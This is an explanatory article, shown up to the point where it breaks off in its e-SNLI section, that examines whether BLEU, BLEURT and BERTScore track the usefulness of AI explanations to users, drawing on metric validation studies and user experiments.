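# Do BLEU and BLEURT measure how useful explanations are to users?

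## How BLEU and BLEURT came to be used for scoring explanations

BLEU and BLEURT are automatic scores for machine-written text. Each measures how closely the text matches a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. Researchers at IBM published BLEU in 2002 to measure progress in machine translation, and researchers at Google published BLEURT in 2020. Other researchers have since applied both scores to the explanations that AI systems give for their answers. These explanations are meant to help people, such as a doctor deciding whether to trust a suggested diagnosis. Researchers who report higher BLEU or BLEURT scores often describe the explanations as better, but comparatively few studies have tested with people whether explanations that match a reference more closely are also more helpful.

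### Three kinds of explanation and their readers

Explanations in language processing come in three main forms. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each. Highlights mark the words of the input that mattered most to the system's output. If a system labels the sentence "I like this movie" as positive, it might highlight "like". Supporting facts are whole sentences that the system picks out of a longer text. When asked for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi, a system answers 900,000 km² and shows two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and one giving the Kalahari's area.

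A free-text explanation is prose that the system writes itself. The standard example comes from *e-SNLI*, a collection of human explanations that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) published. The system reads "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and has to decide whether it follows that a man is touching a truck. It does, and the human explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it."

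Researchers can score highlights and supporting facts by asking people to mark the right words or sentences, then counting how many of them the system also marked. This doesn't work for free-text explanations, because two people who agree on the reason will still write different sentences. So researchers use BLEU and BLEURT, which compare the system's sentence with a reference explanation, or gold explanation.

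The readers of explanations fall roughly into developers, domain experts and lay users. Developers look for faults in the system and may be content with a coloured map of word weights. Schuff and colleagues point out that such a map can take a user without technical training a good deal of effort to understand. Domain experts want to check that a prediction is right and that it rests on the right reasons. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) add a legal motive in their survey, *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*. They interpret the European Union's data protection regulation as giving individuals a right to meaningful explanations of automated decisions. Camburu and colleagues chose free text partly because lay users who have to judge a model's reliability can understand ordinary language without training.

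An explanation can be judged on several properties. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the system reached its answer. Schuff and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment in which a system's explanation is both convincing and faithful. If a second system that reaches the same answer by another route replaces the first, and the explanation stays the same, readers find it as convincing as before, but it is no longer faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which means that the explanation helps the user reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. A measured gain of this kind is a user benefit. A person's opinion of an explanation, for example that it is clear or helpful, is a human rating, and a person can give a high rating without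 gaining anything.

Comparing an explanation with a reference cannot test its faithfulness, because the annotator who wrote the reference was explaining why the answer is correct and knew nothing about the system being scored. BLEU and BLEURT scores can therefore be evidence of plausibility and benefit at most. Sun lists comparison with human-written explanations among the common ways to assess both, along with ratings and task studies. Some papers link similarity and plausibility even more closely. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) treats plausibility as resemblance to human explanations and measures it with a similarity score, though it also reports a study with 48 raters. Under that definition, an explanation with a high similarity score counts as plausible without any reader having to judge it.

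### How BLEU works

In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced the "bilingual evaluation understudy" (BLEU) as a substitute for human evaluation of translations, which they described as slow and expensive. Human evaluation could take weeks or months, but developers changed their systems daily and wanted to know at once whether a change had helped.

BLEU compares n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words, in the machine's text (the candidate) and a reference text. For each n from 1 to 4, it calculates a precision, pₙ, by dividing the number of candidate n-grams that also occur in the reference by the total number of n-grams in the candidate. BLEU clips the count, so each n-gram counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. For example, if the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and the candidate is "the the the the the the the", p₁ is 2/7 because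 "the" appears twice in the reference. Without clipping, p₁ would be a perfect 1.

Very short candidates are another loophole. The two words "of the" can score full precision against a long sentence that contains them. BLEU answers with a brevity penalty, BP. With c for the length of the candidate and r for the length of the reference, BP is 1 if c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The complete score multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

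BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

It runs from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply it by 100.

The truck example shows what this does to explanations. The reference, without capitals and full stop, is "man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it", twelve words. Suppose a system writes the same sentence with "painting" in place of "touching". The explanation is now false, since leaning over a truck does not imply painting it. One changed word spoils one single word, two pairs, two triples and two sequences of four:

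| Length of sequence | In the candidate | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 12 | 11 | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 |
| 2 words | 11 | 9 | 9/11 ≈ 0.82 |
| 3 words | 10 | 8 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 4 words | 9 | 7 | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 |

The product of the four precisions is 7/15, or about 0.467, and its fourth root is about 0.83. Both sentences have twelve words, so the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU is 0.83.

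Another system might write "you cannot lean on something without contact". This explanation is sound, and arguably better than the reference, because it states the general rule that the reference leaves out. But it shares no words with the reference ("lean" does not match "leans"), so all four precisions are 0 and the BLEU score is 0. Even if a few words had matched, the brevity penalty for using seven words against the reference's twelve would have cut the score by about half.

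Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU has to agree with human judgement only on average over a test corpus, and that scores for single sentences will often differ from human judgement. In practice, BLEU adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing, which also makes a total of zero matches very rare. More references mean more chances of a match, so they urged caution in comparing scores from tests with different numbers of references. One human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. They argued that a single reference per sentence could be enough if the test corpus was big and the references did not all come from the same translator, because differences of style would then cancel out.

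That argument is weaker for explanations. A source sentence largely determines what its translation has to say, but the same answer can be explained in very different ways. One person might restate the premise, while another gives the rule behind it. If the references mostly restate the premise and a system regularly gives the rule, the system will consistently lose points, and averaging over many items won't correct for that.

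Researchers have doubted BLEU as a measure of explanations for as long as they have used it that way. When Camburu and colleagues trained a network to explain its answers, its explanations scored a BLEU of 22.40 out of 100. One human annotator's explanations, scored against those of two others, got 22.51, so by this measure the network explained about as well as a person. But when the researchers graded the network's explanations by hand for 80 test items it had answered correctly, only about 35% of the explanations were correct. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for the task and relied on hand grading for the rest of the paper.

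### How BLEURT and BERTScore work

An obvious fix is to compare meanings instead of strings. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) attempts this with a neural network that predicts the rating a person would give. It is built in three stages.

BLEURT is built on BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text to fill in missing words. BERT turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. BLEURT feeds the reference and the candidate into BERT together and takes a single vector that represents the pair. A final layer multiplies this vector by a set of weights and adds a constant to produce the score. The score has no fixed range, so it can be negative.

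The next stage of BLEURT's training uses artificial data. Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions by blanking out words and letting BERT fill the gaps, translating sentences into another language and back, or dropping words. For each pair of original and altered sentences, the network learned to predict nine signals that can be computed without human help. One is the pair's BLEU score, so part of BLEURT's training teaches it to reproduce BLEU. Others are the pair's BERTScore and its score on ROUGE, an older overlap measure based mainly on how much of the reference the candidate recovers. The remaining signals concern whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other, and how probable each is as a back-translation of the other.

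In the last stage, BLEURT is trained on human ratings. Each training example consists of a reference, a candidate and a human rating, and the network is trained to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that rating. Most of the ratings came from an annual machine translation competition and concern news sentences. The 2017 set had 5,360 ratings and the 2019 set had 147,691. The developers also tuned versions on ratings of sentences generated from data tables. From the translation ratings, the network learns how people judge one sentence as a rendering of another. None of the raters was judging an explanation or trying to use one.

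BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) also starts from BERT's word vectors but is not trained on ratings. It pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word of the candidate, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages these values to get recall R. It computes precision P the same way, starting from the candidate's words. The usual score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Zhang and colleagues illustrate the gain over BLEU with the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because it cannot match synonyms.

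In the truck example, BERTScore could match "contact" with "touching", so the sound explanation would no longer score zero. But the false one still shares eleven of its twelve words with the reference, and BERTScore cannot identify the twelfth as the word the whole explanation depends on. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence, but a rare word is not necessarily important to the argument. BLEURT's training on contradictions might have made it somewhat sensitive to such errors. Neither method guarantees that the true explanation will score higher than the false one.

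These scores are also easy to misread. Two unrelated sentences usually have a BERTScore far above zero, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version that subtracts the average for random pairs. In *ProBel* (2026), a study of systems that detect propaganda and explain their verdicts, pairing each reference explanation with another at random gave a BERTScore of 0.58 in Arabic and 0.63 in English. The specially trained models scored only 0.09 higher. *NARRATE* (2026) reports a best BLEU of 0.036 and a best BERTScore of 0.895 for explanations of drivers' actions. Both came from the same model, which would seem bad or good depending on which score a reader took as a grade.

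All three scores are calculated from two texts alone, without using the question the system answered or any information about the person who asked it.

### The assumption, and why developers accept it

A proxy score is computed automatically and used in place of a measurement taken with people. Using proxy scores to evaluate explanations assumes, as Schuff and colleagues put it, that "an improvement in proxy scores implies an increase in user benefits". They knew of no established view on how valid the scores are, meaning how far they measure what researchers use them to measure.

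The assumption is somewhat reasonable, because annotators write explanations they consider adequate, and a text that closely resembles theirs should share some of their merits. Papineni and colleagues reasoned the same way about professional translators. But matching a good translation is nearly the goal of translating, whereas explanations are meant to improve a reader's understanding or decisions, and resemblance to another explanation is less direct evidence of that.

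The stronger reasons are practical. Collecting human ratings is slow and costs money each time, and Sellam and colleagues note that it does not fit into daily model development. Once written, references can be reused to score every later system. BLEU gives the same score for the same texts no matter who runs it, so research groups can compare results without sharing a pool of raters. It is also fast enough for a developer to check each new version of a model during training and keep the best one.

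Automatic metrics are attractive because even ordinary experiments can produce too many sets of explanations to test with users. In *Explainable Multimodal Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Dependency-guided Large Language Model*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested six variants of each of three models on two collections of Twitter posts. They scored all 36 resulting sets of explanations with BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. Most laboratories could not have run 36 user studies. The reference explanations also took little human work, since a larger language model wrote them and the researchers checked a random 10% by hand. The scores therefore measure closeness to a model's explanations rather than to human ones.

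### The practice in 2026

Much of the current use is in recommender systems, which suggest hotels, films or products. In *Contrastive Learning for Aspect Representation towards Explainable Recommendation*, Hasan and Ding (2026) built a system that predicts how a user will rate an item and writes a sentence to justify the recommendation. They judged these explanations only by BLEU and ROUGE, using one sentence from the user's actual review of the item as the reference. A high score therefore means that the system's wording was close to the reviewer's.

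One of their experiments compared the full system with a version that lacked "aspects", topics such as service or price. On restaurant reviews, adding aspects raised BLEU over sequences of up to four words from 7.12 to 7.16 out of 100 and lowered single-word BLEU from 12.94 to 12.60. The gains were larger on film reviews, where single-word BLEU rose from 11.32 to 14.46. The authors infer from results like these that aspects are crucial to the "fluency, relevance, and overall quality of the explanations", and they conclude that their work gives users meaningful justifications and enhances trust, although no user had read any of the explanations.

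Pan and Wei (2026), in *MMP-Refer*, reject BLEU and ROUGE as too shallow to capture meaning. They instead use BLEURT, BERTScore and similar scores "to measure explainability", with references that ChatGPT generated from user profiles and reviews, and leave a human evaluation to an appendix. For sports products, their system scores higher than an off-the-shelf Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on BERTScore (0.60 against 0.51) but lower on BLEURT (0.12 against 0.21). The same reversal occurs for clothing. The two scores therefore cannot both be ranking these systems correctly by how well they explain.

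Other researchers working on the same kinds of task have become wary of such metrics. *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026), also about recommendations, argues that BLEU and ROUGE mainly reward "stylistic overlap rather than explanatory usefulness". *MCERF* (2026), which tests models on questions about engineering documents, found explanations that reached the right verdict by correct reasoning but scored low because their wording and format differed from the reference. It reports BLEU and ROUGE scores "for completeness" but advises against using them as the main criterion.

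## What it would take for a score to measure usefulness

A developer who reports a higher BLEU score as a gain for users assumes that people rate higher-scoring explanations more highly, and that the explanations people rate highly are the ones that help them. Researchers mostly test the first assumption, because ratings are easier to collect than measurements of benefit. Even if both assumptions are true, explanations with higher scores may not help users more.

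### Two positive links can make a negative chain

A correlation coefficient expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It is 1 if they always move together, 0 if they show no such tendency and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Suppose that, for one set of explanations, the score correlates with ratings at a, and ratings correlate with benefit at b. The correlation c between score and benefit then has to satisfy

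ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Schuff and colleagues cite a study of explanations of Bayesian networks in which the highest average correlation between any of eleven scores and human ratings was 0.39. If a is 0.39 and b is, for illustration, 0.50, the product ab is 0.195 and the square root is about 0.797, so c can lie between about −0.60 and 0.99. The higher-scoring explanations might be much more helpful than the others or much less helpful.

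A small invented example shows how a negative result can arise. Eight explanations differ in whether they are fluent and whether they are sound. The score rewards only fluency, readers benefit only from soundness, and raters give one point for fluency and one for soundness.

| Kind of explanation | How many | Score | Rating | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and sound | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fluent but unsound | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
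| Clumsy but sound | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clumsy and unsound | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score correlates with the ratings at 0.50, and the ratings correlate with benefit at 0.50, but the score correlates with benefit at −0.50. A developer who kept the four highest-scoring explanations would keep three unsound ones.

The two links guarantee a positive correlation, c, between score and benefit only if a² + b² is greater than 1. Two correlations of 0.70 fall just short, since c could still be −0.02, while two of 0.85 would put c at 0.44 or higher. Few studies of explanations report correlations that strong, so it is safer to measure benefit and correlate the score with it directly.

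### How to read a reported correlation

Studies use several correlation coefficients, and their values aren't interchangeable. Pearson's r uses the values themselves. It assumes a constant slope between the two quantities, and outliers can distort it, as Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r applied to ranks, so only the order matters. Kendall's τ also uses only the order. It is the share of all item pairs that the two measures order the same way, minus the share they order differently.

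Suppose a score ranks five explanations 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and human raters rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Two of the ten pairs are in the opposite order, so Kendall's τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's ρ for the same data is 0.8. A Kendall correlation of 0.6 in one paper may therefore be no weaker than a Spearman correlation of 0.8 in another.

The correlation between scores and ratings also depends on whether it is calculated across explanations or across systems. An explanation-level correlation uses the score and rating of each explanation. A system-level correlation uses each system's average score and average rating. Averaging partly cancels random errors, so system-level correlations are often much higher. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) found automatic metrics reasonable indicators for whole systems but unreliable for single sentences. *Human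 vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) also reports low sentence-level correlations, and argues that this level is more relevant because developers need it to find errors. A good system-level correlation can help a developer choose between two systems, but it doesn't show that the score is reliable for the explanation a particular user is reading. A study of ten systems also has only ten data points for this correlation.

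Human ratings contain errors of their own. Researchers check them by having two people judge the same items, and often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two coders sorted 200 written answers into three categories and agreed on 86.5% of them, for a kappa of 0.745. On a simpler yes-or-no question about the same answers, they agreed on 97%, but kappa rose only to 0.841 because nearly all the answers belonged in one of the two categories, so the coders would have agreed on about 81% by chance.

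Noisy ratings lower the correlation that a study observes, even when the score is good. The standard correction goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who published it in 1904:

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(reliability of the score × reliability of the ratings)

Reliability here means the correlation between two independent sets of measurements of the same items. BLEU always gives the same result for the same texts, so its reliability is 1. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.39 becomes 0.39/√0.60, or about 0.50, after correction. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.40, which is plausible for a single rater, even a perfect score could correlate with them at no more than 0.63. Averaging more raters raises this limit, because the average of three such raters has a reliability of 0.67 and the average of ten has 0.87.

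The correction removes only random error. If fluent prose misleads all the raters in the same way, their ratings agree and count as reliable, and the corrected figure estimates how well the score correlates with their shared mistake. The correction also does little to show whether the score correlates with benefit. If the correlation is 0.50 between score and ratings, and 0.50 between ratings and benefit, the correlation between score and benefit can still be anything from −0.50 to 1.

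### Whose benefit, and at what task

A claim that a score measures usefulness is incomplete unless it specifies the users and the task. Schuff and colleagues follow the psychologist Denis Hilton in treating explanation as a conversation, in which someone explains something to someone. Even a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to a reader who knows only English. Research they review also found that the effect of an explanation depends strongly on how much its readers know about the subject, and that people who enjoy mental effort gain more from measures that make them engage with explanations. Schuff and colleagues still think researchers can assess quality objectively within a suitable group, because similar readers respond similarly. But a correlation established with lay readers would need testing again before anyone relied on it for doctors.

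Explanations also have several qualities that can vary independently, such as plausibility and faithfulness. A single score merges these qualities, so when it rises, the developer can't tell whether the explanations have become clearer or more complete, or whether one of these has improved at the expense of the other. Users' reports of helpfulness also don't measure how well they perform, so a study of usefulness has to measure the benefit directly, for example by comparing the share of correct decisions people make with and without the explanation.

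Such studies are rare in machine learning. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explanations are valuable only if the people who receive them can understand and act on them. Of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, they found that 11% included a user study, while 56% reported evaluating faithfulness. They used a language model to do the counting, and its answers matched their own on 88% of a sample of 25. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty in practice.

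A usable score must also respond to differences of the size found between real systems. Developers usually compare two decent systems, and a score might rank those no better than chance even if it correlates highly with usefulness across a collection that runs from gibberish to expert prose, where a high correlation is easy to get. Finally, the score must stay valid once developers start to optimise for it, because a measure that becomes a target tends to lose its value as a measure (Goodhart's law).

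### What translation researchers established

Researchers have tested BLEU most thoroughly in machine translation. The original test compared five translators of Chinese news into English: three commercial programs and two people. Papineni and colleagues asked ten native speakers of English and ten native speakers of Chinese to rate the translations from 1 to 5. The English speakers' average ratings correlated with BLEU at 0.99, and the Chinese speakers' at 0.96. The two best programs had BLEU scores of 0.083 and 0.093, and the English speakers also rated the higher-scoring one slightly better.

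This evidence is strong, but it comes from only five data points, and the large gap between the machines and the humans accounts for much of the correlation. The lower-scoring human translator got 0.193, twice the best program's score. The English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency, clearly preferred one of the human translators. The Chinese speakers, who could compare the translations with the originals, found no significant difference between the two, although BLEU scored them 0.193 and 0.257. So even in this study, BLEU's agreement with the judges depended on who was judging and what they were looking for.

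Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* (2006) that machine translation research relied too heavily on BLEU. They showed that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and gave two examples where BLEU scores did not correlate with human judgement.

The fullest assessment is Reiter's 2018 paper *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, which collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter compares BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A trial of an AIDS drug, for example, may measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of whether patients live longer or better. Medical researchers accept a surrogate only after validation studies have shown that it predicts the outcome. Reiter counts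 a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as too weak to rely on. He took these thresholds from work based on the criteria of a German institute that assesses medical treatments.

BLEU met this standard only for comparing whole translation systems, where its correlations were mostly medium or high. Its correlations were poor for individual translations. For other systems that generate text, they were poor both for whole systems and for individual texts. Even for whole translation systems, the correlations varied widely from year to year. For German-to-English news translation, the correlation in an annual competition was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English-to-German it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014, though the organisers had switched from Spearman's coefficient to Pearson's in the last year. A researcher about to use BLEU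 on a new set of systems could hardly have predicted how high the correlation would be.

Almost all of this evidence concerns the first link. Only one of the 34 papers compared system-level BLEU with how well people performed a task, and all its correlations were low or negative. None of the studies measured how a system affected its real-world users. Reiter concluded that BLEU is suitable for its original purpose, which is helping developers of translation systems discard bad ideas quickly. He also concluded that researchers should not use it for other kinds of text, for single texts or as the main evidence that a system works. He suggested that companies could help by publishing how BLEU compares with the results of their A/B tests, in which different customers receive different versions of a service.

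BLEURT was trained to predict human ratings, so it directly targets the first link in the chain. If it predicted ratings perfectly, a would be 1 and the formula would reduce to c = b, so BLEURT would track benefit only as well as the ratings do. Because BLEURT learned from ratings of translations, separate evidence is needed to show that it predicts ratings of explanations.

Translation researchers have not settled on a view of BLEU since Reiter's review. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), the 2022 report of an annual metrics competition, has the subtitle "Stop Using BLEU". It compared metrics in 201 settings. BLEU came last of the 13 metrics that use a reference translation, with an average rank of 5.31, while BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, was near the top with 1.91. The human judgements came from professional translators and trained annotators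 who marked individual errors, because earlier work had shown that crowdsourced ratings were unreliable for good translations.

They also tested optimising for a metric by having the same program produce many candidate translations and selecting those that scored best on BLEU or on BLEURT. For English to German, the translators counted fewer weighted errors per segment in the BLEU selection (0.96) than in the BLEURT selection (1.11). For Chinese to English, they counted fewer in the BLEURT selection (2.51) than in the BLEU selection (3.00). Optimising for the metric that agreed better with human judgement did not reliably give the better translation.

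Three years later, Lavie and colleagues measured how often each metric ordered pairs of translation systems as human judges did, allowing for how certain each ordering was. BLEU scored 0.770, now ahead of COMET-22 (0.709), a metric trained on human ratings that had come second in 2022. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model prompted to grade translations, led with 0.849. A control metric calculated from the source text alone, without the translations, scored 0.509, so BLEU was roughly halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. On individual segments, BLEU and COMET-22 scored almost the same.

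The organisers had chosen longer and harder texts and a wider range of languages than before, but they could not fully explain the change. They also analysed translation systems that "hill-climb" metrics, meaning that they raise their scores by optimising for them. When the organisers repeated the comparison with selected systems only, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and BLEU did not change. This fits the suspicion that developers had made trained metrics less informative by tuning their systems towards them. After well over fifteen years of yearly tests, how these metrics rank still depends on the texts, languages and systems compared, and nobody has tested explanations on anything like this scale.

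### The case for ranking systems on average

Defenders of proxy scores can accept most of this and still argue that a developer only needs a score that usually ranks the better system first, even if it misjudges some individual explanations. Papineni and colleagues relied on this argument for BLEU and summed it up as "quantity leads to quality".

A small sample of human ratings can be a worse guide than an automatic metric. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, point out that human ratings are right on average but vary a great deal, whereas metrics are biased but more consistent. Suppose that two systems truly differ by 0.1 on a five-point scale, and that the difference between their ratings on a single item has a standard deviation of 1. The average of 50 such differences then has a standard error of about 0.14 and will favour the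 wrong system about 24% of the time. A metric that ordered four out of five such pairs correctly would do better. Wei and Jia found that machine translation metrics do beat human ratings when there are few ratings or when the systems are close in quality.

Averaging doesn't remove bias, however. If a metric lowers every system's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. But a mismatch in style, such as giving general rules where the references restate the premise, lowers some systems' scores more than others, and testing on more items only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. In translation, the "truth" in these comparisons is the average rating that an unlimited number of judges would give. For usefulness, it would have to be measured benefit to users.

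To show that a score measures how useful explanations are, researchers would need to test a fair number of systems and measure how much each one helps the same kind of user with the same task. The systems should include some that explain in different ways and some that are close in quality. The score would have to predict how the systems rank by how much they help, including for systems and tasks outside the original study. High correlations with ratings would not be enough.

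A more modest use of proxies makes fewer demands. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine a small number of human judgements with automatic scores for many more items. To estimate the difference between two systems, they calculate

λ × (average score difference on unrated items) + average of (human difference − λ × score difference) on rated items

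The second term corrects the bias of the first, and λ sets the weight of the automatic score. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, however biased the score is. A good score makes the estimate more precise. When there are far more unrated than rated items, the share of human judgements saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the score differences and the human differences for the two systems. A correlation of 0.39 would save about 15% of the judgements, and one of 0.70 about 49%. A negative correlation also saves some, because r is squared.

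Gao and colleagues tested the method on ratings of translations, but the formula doesn't require them. A researcher who could measure the benefit of each item could use those measurements instead. BLEU or BLEURT would then reduce the cost of a user study, and the researcher wouldn't have to assume that the score measures usefulness.

### What an explanation is worth to a decision-maker

All of this assumes a definition of benefit. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use one from decision theory, in which the value of an explanation is how much it improves someone's decisions. To apply it, a researcher specifies the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the prior probability of each state, and a utility for every combination of action and state.

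Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one has a fixed utility between 0 and 1, say 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows only this rate does best by ordering no biopsies, which gives an average utility of 0.5. A doctor who could identify every sick patient would average 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. An explanation could therefore raise the first doctor's average by at most 0.2.

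Guo and colleagues define three values on this basis. The theoretic value is how much better the best possible decisions are with the information about each case than without it. They estimated it at about 0.12 for a version of the biopsy problem based on hospital records and chest X-rays. The human-complementary value is the part of the available information that people's unaided decisions don't already reflect. The behavioural value is the explanation's actual effect. Measuring it requires an experiment in which one group decides with the explanation and another without it, and the value is the difference in their average utility.

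They also prove that a perfectly rational agent who has the case data gains nothing from an explanation, because the system computes the explanation from those data and its own prediction and so can't add new information. Explanations can help only because real people don't draw every conclusion that the data support. In the truck example, the reader already has the sentence about the man leaning on the truck, and the explanation adds the step from leaning to touching, which is useful only if the reader would have missed it.

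A reanalysis of two earlier experiments shows how much the effect of explanations can vary. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were not very good at it without help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's verdict raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, so most of the gain may have had little to do with what the highlights conveyed. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation, including some written by experts, changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues found that these explanations held almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions reflected.

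BLEU and BLEURT contain nothing that corresponds to a state, an action or a utility, so an explanation gets the same score whether or not its reader would have decided correctly without it. The decision-theoretic approach requires someone to choose the task and the utilities, and there must be a fact about which decision was right. These requirements are easier to meet for a biopsy than for an explanation that serves a person's right to know why a bank refused a loan. But the approach lets researchers test whether a score correlates with the behavioural value of each system's explanations.

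### A direct test

Baer and colleagues ran an experiment in 2026 that comes close to what validating BLEU would require, though it tested correctness rather than BLEU. Correctness is how accurately an explanation shows what a system based its decision on. Some earlier studies had only compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. Others had compared explanation methods that also differed in appearance and complexity, so nobody could tell which difference had affected users. Baer and colleagues varied only correctness, setting it at four levels.

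The researchers generated jagged curves and added either a peak or a valley to each at a random position. A simulated AI labelled each curve A or B depending on whether a peak or a valley had been added. The curves had other bumps of similar size, so participants could not easily find the added one by eye. The explanation was a coloured band highlighting part of the curve. For one group, the band covered the decisive stretch exactly, apart from some visual noise. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right place. Correctness in this experiment was therefore also overlap with a reference, but the reference was known to be true.

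The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 |

More correct explanations helped users more, but not in proportion to their correctness. Raising correctness from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out a gain of 10 points or more. The results for the increase from 85% to 100% were inconclusive. A metric that tracked correctness accurately would therefore have risen between 55% and 70% even though users gained almost nothing.

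The averages also hide large differences between participants. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, while many others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Better explanations mainly increased the number of people who worked out what to do. Participants' own opinions would have given a more flattering picture, since 37% of those with the least correct explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with the most correct ones.

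The experiment used an artificial task, and its explanations were highlights, not prose. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a poor one is better than none. Predicting an AI's answers is also only one way an explanation can help. But researchers could adapt the design. To test BLEU, they could write some explanations that are equally sound but differ in their overlap with the reference, and others that overlap equally but differ in soundness, then measure how well people decide with each. If people benefited from soundness but not from overlap, BLEU could predict usefulness only to the extent that the two are correlated in real systems. The study would be affordable for a simple task with lay users. Baer and colleagues paid £3 per person and planned for 50 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Ten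 groups of that size would cost £1,500 in payments to participants.

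## The e-SNLI study: large score gaps, few rating gaps

A 2021 study, one of the larger tests of whether scores track human ratings, compared seven systems that explain their answers on e-SNLI, the dataset the truck example comes from. The systems' BLEU and BLEURT scores differed widely, but few of the differences in their human ratings were statistically significant. How much this counts against the scores depends on how small a rating difference the study could detect and how good the reference explanations were.

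### The task and the references

e-SNLI extends a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows, contradiction if the two can't both be true, and neutral if the premise doesn't settle the matter. The original dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. Its premises are image captions, as *NILE* (2020) recounts, and crowdworkers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label.

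People rarely need help with such questions, since they already know that an adult who holds a stick is not empty-handed. Camburu and colleagues wanted explanations because systems can get the labels right by using shortcuts. For instance, a hypothesis containing "nobody" is usually a contradiction, and a system that sees only the hypothesis can get 67% of the labels right. When the researchers trained a network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, only about 7 of the first 100 were correct.

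The references came from 6,325 crowdworkers, who were asked to highlight the words that decided the label and then write an explanation that reused at least half of them. Workers also rewrote the 11% of explanations that followed uninformative templates, such as "just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Each training pair has one explanation, and each test pair has three.

These rules probably make the references more alike than free explanations would be, which should help BLEU. But *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls automatic scoring on e-SNLI unreliable because valid explanations vary widely in wording. According to the paper, researchers sample 50 to 100 reference explanations and compare them with the system's by hand. A talk at the Lamarr Institute (2025) reported that measures of shared vocabulary, syntax and meaning all failed to show whether two explanations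 of a label make essentially the same point.

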